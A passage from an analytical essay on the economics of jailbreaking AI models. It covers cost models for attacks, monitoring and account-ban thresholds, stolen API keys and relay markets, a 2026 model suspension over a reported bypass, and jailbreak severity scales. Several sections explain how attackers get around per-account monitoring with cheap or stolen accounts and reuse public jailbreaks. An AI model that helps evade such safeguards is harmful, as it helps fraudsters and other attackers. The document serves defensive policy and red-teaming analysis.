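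Account checks, rate limits and higher prices raise c, the cost of each use, so they mainly affect heavy users. If a developer allowed each account 100 requests a day, an automated search of 660,000 queries would take a hundred accounts 66 days. The limit would not affect someone who asks three questions a day about a weapon.

Defences outside the model raise t. They include bank checks on new payees, software updates and controls on dangerous materials. They affect everyone who has to get past them, but bank checks don't affect a spy who only wants to read emails.

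The table doubles each cost in turn for three attacks from earlier examples, all with a $4,000 jailbreak. The jailbreak lasts for 100,000 answers in the scam and for the whole weapon project. The costs outside the model are one cent per recipient for turning passwords into money, $7 per victim for identity documents, and $20,000 for equipment.

| Attack | Cost now | F doubled | c doubled | t doubled |
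|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing template, per recipient | 1.4 cents | 1.8 cents | 1.4 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Week-long scam conversation, per victim | $26.60 | $32.20 | $40.60 | $33.60 |
| Weapon project, whole attack | $24,030 | $28,030 | $24,060 | $44,030 |

A novice with just under $30,000 could still afford the weapon project if F doubled, but not if equipment prices doubled. The scammer suffers most from a rise in c. Halving L would raise the scammer's costs by the same amount as doubling F, but wouldn't raise the phisher's costs at all.

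### Making jailbreaks slow enough to catch

Anthropic's plan for Fable 5 combines two of these terms. The company aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the successful ones through monitoring. According to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), universal jailbreaks should be slow and costly enough that Anthropic can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. A high F therefore gives Anthropic time to keep L short through monitoring.

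The plan works better against fraud and mass hacking than against a single grave attack. A jailbreak that fails after a hundred uses loses most of its value to a fraudster, but by then someone building a weapon may already have the answers they needed.

To make the monitoring possible, Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, including traffic from business customers whose data would normally have been deleted at once. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it isn't enough. But if a project made three requests a day for 100 days, the store would never hold more than 90 of its 300 requests at any one time.

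Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a replacement that lets them keep the data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still search it for misuse, but the alerts go to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

This arrangement should work well against an outsider using a stolen key, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It offers less protection if the customer's own staff misuse the model and also review the alerts. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no retention, so a thief with one of their keys would have been harder to spot during that time.

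### How monitoring changes the price of an automated search

AISI ran its automated search for jailbreaks on accounts exempt from bans. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which means looking for misuse across many requests and accounts together.

Suppose 300,000 of an attacker's queries each trigger a flag, the developer closes each account after 100 flags, and a replacement account costs $5. The attacker would need 3,000 accounts, at a total of $15,000. A search that cost $330 in model fees would now cost $15,330, about 46 times as much.

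The result depends heavily on two of these invented numbers:

| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed | At $0.26 each | At $5 each | At $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | $78 | $1,500 | $9,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | $780 | $15,000 | $90,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | $7,800 | $150,000 | $900,000 |

An expert who worked by hand and triggered 500 flags would lose five accounts, or $25 at the middle price. Adding the 27 hours that experts needed on average against Anthropic's original classifiers would bring the total to about $2,725. Monitoring of this kind could therefore make skilled manual work cheaper than automation again.

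Counting flags separately for each account is also the weakest version of batch-level monitoring. Three thousand new accounts that send similar requests form a pattern. A developer who links them can close them together, or patch the weakness before the search finishes, so the attacker can no longer start over by opening a new account.

Some attackers could pay for the accounts anyway. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people who copy its models' abilities by training other models on their answers often use thousands of fake accounts.

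### What replacement accounts really cost

Opening an online account often requires a phone number that can receive a code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports what sellers charge to complete this step on more than 500 social and commercial platforms. The average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply. These figures suggest that a phone check alone adds much less than $5 to the price of an account in most countries, although they aren't prices for AI accounts.

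Not every purchased phone number works. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At a 21% success rate, paying 26 cents per attempt comes to about $1.24 per verified account.

Developers can demand more than a phone number, such as a payment card or an identity document, but a stolen account has already passed those checks. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes how criminals take login tokens and API keys (codes that let software use a paid service) from infected computers. A login token lets the thief in without a password or a second login check. One collection of stolen data, posted in August 2026, came from 5,871 computers and held thousands of valid tokens for technology and AI services.

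Stolen access is cheap. Rescana, a security company, says AI credentials sell for as little as $30 per account, though it gives little evidence. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a marketplace that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% off. Kirk found discounts of up to 90%.

A stolen business key may also stay active after more flags than a new account would. The thief's requests are mixed in with the owner's ordinary traffic, and a developer will hesitate to cut off a bank over a hundred suspicious queries. One organisation in Kirk's article ran up a bill of nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Spending caps and limits on where a key works would reduce the damage, but the customer has to set them up.

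Many buyers never hold an account with the developer. They pay a relay service, which passes their requests through its own pool of accounts. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, explains that relays can't make money by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount, so many turn to stolen credentials. *Feyospace-v1*, a 2026 paper, describes a grey market in which accounts from many sources become interchangeable stock. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) studied 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, selecting only relays with a minimum deposit of $15 or less.

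When a developer bans one of these accounts, the relay bears the loss and the customer can continue. The relay probably wouldn't accept such losses indefinitely. In the invented case, a customer who paid a few hundred dollars would get $15,000 worth of the relay's accounts banned, so the relay would have good reason to drop that customer. The customer also can't be sure which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines deceptive claims by such services. An attacker who searched for a jailbreak through a dishonest relay might end up with one for the wrong model.

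### The safety margin and its cost to honest users

Stronger classifiers also inconvenience people who mean no harm. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. A jailbreak that fools the classifiers slightly gets only those requests through. An attacker has to fool them by much more to get dangerous requests through, which raises F.

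Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, usually by passing the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. Even a rate below 5% can affect far more honest users than attackers. Suppose ten out of a million sessions are malicious, and safeguards intervene in 4% of the million. If they catch all ten, they also interrupt 39,990 honest sessions, about 4,000 for each malicious one.

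Biologists bore much of the burden of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it had no precise way to separate medical research from weapons research. Researchers developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and a request about such work can look alarming. After an update in August, the company passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, though virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted.

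After the bypass that preceded the June suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also inconvenienced programmers by flagging more harmless coding. By September, Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than before, partly because it had begun to allow searches for software flaws.

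A wide margin also makes monitoring harder. An honest company that runs 10,000 sessions a month and is flagged in 2% of them would reach a ban threshold of 100 flags in about two weeks. The developer would have to raise the threshold or find a better signal than the number of flags. Raising the threshold to 1,000 flags would cut the attacker's bill for $5 accounts from $15,000 to $1,500. Developers therefore have to consider the margin and the ban threshold together.

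### When a charge falls on everyone

Charging more for every request might seem simpler than guessing who is dishonest. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a similar defense against spam, later known as proof-of-work, in which a computer would have to solve a puzzle for each email it sent. This would take an ordinary sender a few seconds of computing time, but a spammer sending millions of messages would need more computing time than they had.

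Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email. At that price, the puzzles would have to limit each machine to 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

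A limit of 2,000 is 33 times what the average computer needed. But spammers would buy machines that solved the puzzles up to four times as fast as ordinary ones, which could cut the margin to about eight times.

Spammers could also steal the computing time. If they controlled a million hijacked machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, with puzzles that take nearly six minutes each. The gap would shrink to a factor of about four.

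Gaps this small are not enough, because many honest senders are far from average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The fairest comparison is by the hour, because spammers' machines can run all day while many people switch on a computer shortly before they write. By that measure, the limits would have hindered between 5% and 13% of customers. The scheme would have worked only if honest and dishonest use had differed by many orders of magnitude.

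A general price rise for AI models would have the same weakness. If each answer cost a dollar instead of ten cents, a week-long scam conversation would cost $140, which is little next to a $10,000 gain. An honest company that uses a million answers a month would pay an extra $900,000 each month. Attackers using stolen keys would pass the charge on to the keys' owners, just as spammers would have passed the puzzles on to the owners of hijacked machines. Developers also compete on price, and attackers get the same discounts as other customers. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work and up to about 45% less for long automated tasks.

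Later proposals required different amounts of work for different senders or messages. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, accepted Laurie and Clayton's figures but argued that senders shouldn't all face the same puzzle. About 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious, so newcomers and known spammers would get hard puzzles and senders with a clean record easy ones. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring work only for messages that a filter had already flagged as suspicious.

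AI developers can do much the same by setting tighter limits for new accounts and for accounts with many flags. But Liu assumed the system would detect a hijacked machine within minutes. If a thief can use a stolen AI account for weeks, the account's good record helps the thief avoid the tighter limits.

### The ceiling set by substitutes

All defences on a particular model share a limit, because the attacker can use a different one. Let P be the cost of getting help from a model, including any jailbreak, and G the attacker's expected gain with that help. An attacker who wants money will break into the stronger model, s, instead of using a weaker one, w, only if

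P<sub>s</sub> − P<sub>w</sub> < G<sub>s</sub> − G<sub>w</sub>

The left side is the extra cost of the stronger model, and the right side is the extra gain from using it. If the weaker model does the job just as well, the right side is zero, and the attacker will pay no more than the weaker model costs.

Getting past a model's refusals can take little expertise. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, for FAR.AI in May. The model refused every dangerous request made directly, but three attacks that needed no advanced expertise succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

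The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work, or $25, $75 and $250 at $100 an hour. The testers were professionals and a novice might need longer, but the quickest attack reused, unchanged, a public jailbreak written for the previous version. DeepSeek could block it on its own service but can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so L has no practical limit there.

For any task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do well enough, raising the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 from $14,200 to $142,000 would therefore make almost no difference to the attacker. Attackers would do less harm with Anthropic's model, but their victims would be no safer. The hundredfold gap in jailbreak prices between leading closed models has the same effect on a smaller scale, because attackers can switch to a model that is cheaper to jailbreak.

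The formula leaves out some drawbacks of switching. For example, scam syndicates have told their staff to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance, and running a large model privately requires expensive hardware.

Defences outside the model don't have this ceiling. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer slows the thief down no matter which model wrote the email. Attackers can still look for ways around the defence, as romance scammers do when they ask for cryptocurrency instead of a bank transfer. When Russia banned account registration by third parties, sellers of fake accounts stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

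### When the stronger model is still worth breaking into

Attackers will pay more to jailbreak a strong model when the alternative is much less capable. Suppose a hacker expects to gain $20,000 with a weak model and $100,000 with a strong one. The hacker would pay up to $80,000 more for the strong model, so a jailbreak cost of $14,200 wouldn't deter them but a cost of $142,000 would. Further work on the classifiers would be worthwhile against this attacker.

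Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, seems to have had such a lead when it came out. Anthropic reported that it scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as exploit development. Anthropic also judged that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers in biology.

A benchmark lead can overstate a stronger model's advantage to an attacker, because an attacker with a cheaper model can try more often. If a weak model succeeds once in ten attempts at $1 each, a success costs $10. If a strong model succeeds eight times in ten at $20 each, a success costs $25. Similarly, Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that the DeepSeek model refused none of 840 security tasks and cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model tested. Fireworks sells access to the DeepSeek model, so it has a commercial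 interest in the comparison.

Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. Software can check within seconds whether an exploit opened the system. A novice who follows wrong laboratory instructions may lose weeks before finding out. The same difference between two models could therefore matter much more for building a biological weapon than for hacking.

Developers can concentrate their safeguards on the tasks where their models are furthest ahead of widely available ones. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees little reason to block it from finding the rest, since defenders need to find flaws too. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws but not write exploits for them. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, which fits this restriction, though Anthropic may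 have had other reasons for it.

As open-weight models improve, they will catch up with the strongest model on any given task, so safeguards on the strongest model only delay misuse. The value of a delay of several months depends on what defenders can do in that time.

### What vetted access adds

Vetted access lets defenders use the stronger model during that delay. The developer checks the identity of a person or organisation, then removes some of the safeguards for them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders and operators of critical software so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. It has since set up separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with suitable biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can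 hinder some legitimate researchers.

These programmes address a problem that better classifiers can't fully solve. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may send the same request as a criminal. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and it plans to block many such requests for the public until it can limit them to people it trusts. Once honest specialists have another way to get access, the developer can keep a wide safety margin for everybody else while blocking less legitimate work. This is close to Liu's idea of easier puzzles for trusted senders.

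Restricting access burdens honest people who don't work for an eligible institution. In September 2026, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include others abroad. An independent researcher, or a hospital in a poorer country, may wait much longer for access than a large American company while facing the same attackers.

Vetting also gives attackers a new target. If breaking Fable 5's safeguards costs more than $14,200 and stealing a login from a vetted laboratory costs $1,000, a criminal will try to steal the login. Developers therefore need to monitor vetted accounts closely too, even though their users have good reasons to send the requests that would look most suspicious from anyone else.

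## Rating a newly reported jailbreak

However much a developer raises attackers' costs, somebody will eventually report a way past the safeguards. The developer then has to decide how quickly to respond, and a government may have to decide whether to step in. Both need to estimate who could use the jailbreak and what they would gain from it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had about a day to make such an estimate and reached opposite conclusions.

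### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to a small group of trusted organisations. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, declined to discuss what it had told the government.

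On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The export control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

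Anthropic complained that the order did not explain the government's concern. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a threat to national security. An unnamed official said the administration did not see other companies' models as such a threat because none surpassed Mythos. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

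Anthropic replied that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In Anthropic's later tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among the models that matched Fable 5, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 matched it on the exploit code. The company also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule of recalling models over them would halt almost all new releases.

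Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and now runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than the report justified. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that defenders need models that can answer them.

On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extraordinarily strong. Christopher Padilla, a former export control official, welcomed the decision but also saw the administration's record on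 AI as a lesson in "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about what the bypass had produced. Its tests can't show whether someone could have developed the bypass into something worse, and that possibility may be closer to what the officials feared.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed standard to argue from. On June 30, Anthropic outlined one, which it calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, and it published a fuller draft a few days later. Its partners on the scale include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it wouldn't apply to a jailbreak that helps with a chemical weapon.

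The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is several times as serious as the one below. To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
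- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. If it works on only a single vulnerability, it scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

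If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak level 0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Mitchell (2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is level 4, and a prompt that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is level 0.

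Most of the axes correspond to a term in the cost formula, (F/L + c)/m + t, though not exactly.

| Axis | Closest term |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker's extra gain over a weaker tool, and any fall in t |
| Breadth | L, for attacks that need many different answers |
| Ease of weaponization | c if the effort recurs with each use, F if it doesn't |
| Discoverability | F |

Capability gain mainly affects what the attacker earns, but it can also lower t if the model takes over work that the attacker would otherwise do by hand. Ease of weaponization combines effort spent once with effort repeated in every attack, and a threat model should keep the two separate.

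### What the axes leave out

No axis measures m, the number of victims per output. A jailbreak that reveals one flaw in a program gets a breadth score of zero whether the program has ten users or ten million. Anthropic allows for this by letting the assessor raise the level if the output is severe enough, for example if it reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software. How much the number of victims affects the rating therefore depends on the assessor's judgement, although that number can change the cost per victim of a mass attack more than anything else.

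The scale also covers L only partly, because breadth measures how varied a jailbreak's uses are, not how soon the developer will fix it. The assessor can raise the level if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models can outlive one company's fix, and a different scoring system takes this into account. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses four shares, each between 0 and 1:

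score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × topics covered + 0.3 × quality of output)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three topics, and produces output of 80% quality, which gives a score of 6.95. But this formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that made every model output a well-known tutorial could get the maximum score.

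Neither system accounts for the attacker's motive or budget. Help with breaking into one ministry's network might be worthless to a ransomware gang that expects the ministry not to pay, but worth years of effort to a foreign intelligence service. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the setting matters too, since the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can act on a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot.

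Finally, the axes describe the jailbreak as it is, but somebody may improve it. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below, making a level-4 jailbreak 125 times as serious as a level-1 jailbreak. If a level-1 jailbreak has a 2% chance of leading to a level-4 one, the expected seriousness of that outcome is two and a half times the seriousness of the level-1 jailbreak itself. The US government could have defended its order with an argument like this, but it would have had to explain why it thought the chance was that high.

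### Why the same output can fall to level 0

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and the model finds the flaw, which no other tool can find. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak's level is high. In a third case, someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is at level 0. The rule against lowering a level therefore applies only within one assessment, and a later assessment can assign a lower level.

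The older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired the scale, treats Log4Shell very differently. It rates software flaws from 0 to 10 by how easy they are to exploit and how much damage results. CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* works through Log4Shell's score of 10.0. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without logging in or tricking a user, and the damage is high on every measure. The score has stayed the same since 2021 because none of these factors has changed.

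Both ratings make sense because they inform different decisions. Someone who still runs the unfixed software is at high risk and should update it. An AI developer who stopped a model from finding Log4Shell would protect almost nobody, because attackers could find it with a scanner instead.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would be at level 0 if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would have narrowed the dispute to a question engineers can test, though it would not have settled it automatically. Anthropic had already checked Amazon's findings against GPT-5.5 when it published its statement on June 12, and the controls stayed in place for another 18 days.

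Measuring against existing tools has a drawback when several models have the same weakness. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and each model has a jailbreak that unblocks the same attack. If the baseline for each company includes the other four models, all five jailbreaks are at level 0. The companies could stop the attack, but only if they all fixed their models. A jailbreak rated 0 may therefore still enable a harmful attack, even though one developer's fix would achieve little.

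### Two jailbreaks with the same total

This example compares two invented jailbreaks. A skilled team spends four weeks finding the first, at a cost of $16,000. It gets a model to write expert-level exploits for many kinds of system, but each attack takes four hours of careful prompting, worth $400. The second is a short prompt that anybody can copy from a public forum. It unblocks one routine task and saves a beginner a little time.

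For simplicity, suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. Suppose also that the first jailbreak lasts for 100 attacks, and that each attack with the second costs ten cents in model usage. The gains are averaged over all attacks, including failed ones, and count only what the jailbreak adds to existing tools.

| | Expert's jailbreak | Pasted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 4 | 1 |
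| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |
| Cost per attack | $560 | $0.10 |
| Extra gain per attack | $5,000 | $0.50 |

The totals are equal, so both jailbreaks get the same provisional level. The team would make $444,000 from its 100 attacks. People using the pasted prompt would together need about 1.1 million attacks to make as much.

The developer should also respond to the two jailbreaks differently. It can copy the pasted prompt from the forum and train a classifier on it, and speed matters most because thousands of people may already be using it. Few people could use the expert's jailbreak, but they include states and ransomware gangs, for whom $560 per attack is a minor expense. The developer should search its stored traffic for signs of the expert's technique and privately warn other companies whose models may share the weakness.

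#### When adding scores is reasonable

Anthropic describes its levels as logarithmic in spirit. If the points on each axis are too, adding the scores amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent, which is a reasonable way to compare expected harm. A jailbreak that is a thousand times as powerful as another but a thousandth as accessible should then get the same total, because the expected harm would be about the same.

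But this fails when an attacker faces a threshold. Raising the cost per attack from $100 to $1,000 doesn't stop someone who gains $5,000 from each attack, but it makes attacks unprofitable for someone who gains $500. The same point on the scale can therefore mean stopping all of one group of attackers and none of another.

The rule against lowering a level makes some of these errors permanent. An assessor can raise the expert's jailbreak if its level seems too low, but can't lower the pasted prompt if its level seems too high. If many trivial prompts end up at high levels, people may stop taking those levels seriously.

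CVSS offers two remedies. The first is to publish the value of each measure behind a score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from the organisation that owns CVSS, requires this of anyone who publishes a score. A developer could do the same by writing "4-4-1-1" or "1-1-4-4" next to the level, which would show that the two jailbreaks have little in common.

The second remedy is to let experts rank whole combinations of scores. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups, then used experts' comparisons of the groups to order them from least to most severe. Four axes with five possible scores each produce only 625 combinations, so a panel could rank jailbreaks the same way with much less sorting.

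Even a well-designed severity score can mislead people who use it alone. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which software flaws to fix by their CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random. The score doesn't reflect whether anybody is exploiting a flaw, or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores.

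### When someone automates the technique

Two of the four scores can change quickly. Suppose someone writes software that does the expert's four hours of prompting for a dollar. Ease of weaponization then rises from 1 to 4, and the total rises from 10 to 13. The cost per attack falls from $560 to $161, most of which is now each attack's share of the original $16,000.

The number of attacks could grow much more than this fall in cost suggests. An expert who works eight hours a day can carry out two attacks a day, while the software could run hundreds at once. If the software's author then posts it online, discoverability rises to 4, the total reaches 16, and other attackers can use the jailbreak without spending anything to discover it. The pasted prompt, which started with the same total as the expert's jailbreak, is still at 10.

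This kind of automation has already happened in the UK AI Security Institute's $330 search and in the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

An assessor can prepare for this by rating each jailbreak twice, once as it stands and once as if someone had automated and published it. The expert's jailbreak would get 10 and 16, and the pasted prompt 10 both times. A large gap between the two ratings is a reason to fix a jailbreak early, while few people can use it. The second rating is only a worst case, though, since some techniques depend on judgement that software can't yet supply.

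Defenders have a better way to keep up with such changes for software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses data on attacks from several security companies to estimate the probability that somebody will exploit a particular flaw in the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be hard to build because most evidence of their use is in AI developers' private records.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

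In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS and lists three criteria: capability gains, scope, and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match three of Anthropic's four axes but leave out the fourth, discoverability.

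If the Forum's ratings do ignore discoverability, the two invented jailbreaks would no longer tie. The expert's jailbreak would total 9 and the pasted prompt 6. A rating without discoverability also stays the same when somebody posts the technique online. This makes it a more stable description of the jailbreak but a worse guide to how fast a developer has to act, so the developer would need to track publication separately.

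The Forum's proposal may also reach more companies. OpenAI was not among the partners that Anthropic named when it announced the CJS scale. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. A common rating would let a company that receives a warning see how serious the sender thinks the jailbreak is without learning the sender's private criteria.

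### Who should assign the rating

Under either system, a developer could still end up grading jailbreaks of its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Gleave, who has tested models for several companies, says they listen to reports but dispute how serious the findings are. Both still support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other catastrophic risks.

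The rule that a level can't fall below the sum offers little protection against this incentive, because the developer also chooses the scores that go into the sum. A developer that wants a low rating only needs to be lenient about the capability gain, because if it scores that axis as zero, nobody scores the other three.

Resilient Cyber would prefer to give the scale to an independent organisation and suggests OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI weaknesses. The author helped to found that project and acknowledges the bias. The largest developers seem to be moving in another direction. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027.

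Government grading isn't clearly an improvement if officials act without publishing any criteria, as they did in June. As an interim compromise, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish criteria detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, and let researchers appeal ratings to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics.

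Capability gain is the score most worth checking this way, because a score of zero ends the assessment and an outsider can test it directly. The developer would name the weaker models it used for comparison, as Anthropic did in June, and give the expert the tasks it ran on them. The expert might have to keep those tasks secret, since they may contain working attacks, but could still publish whether the weaker models completed them.
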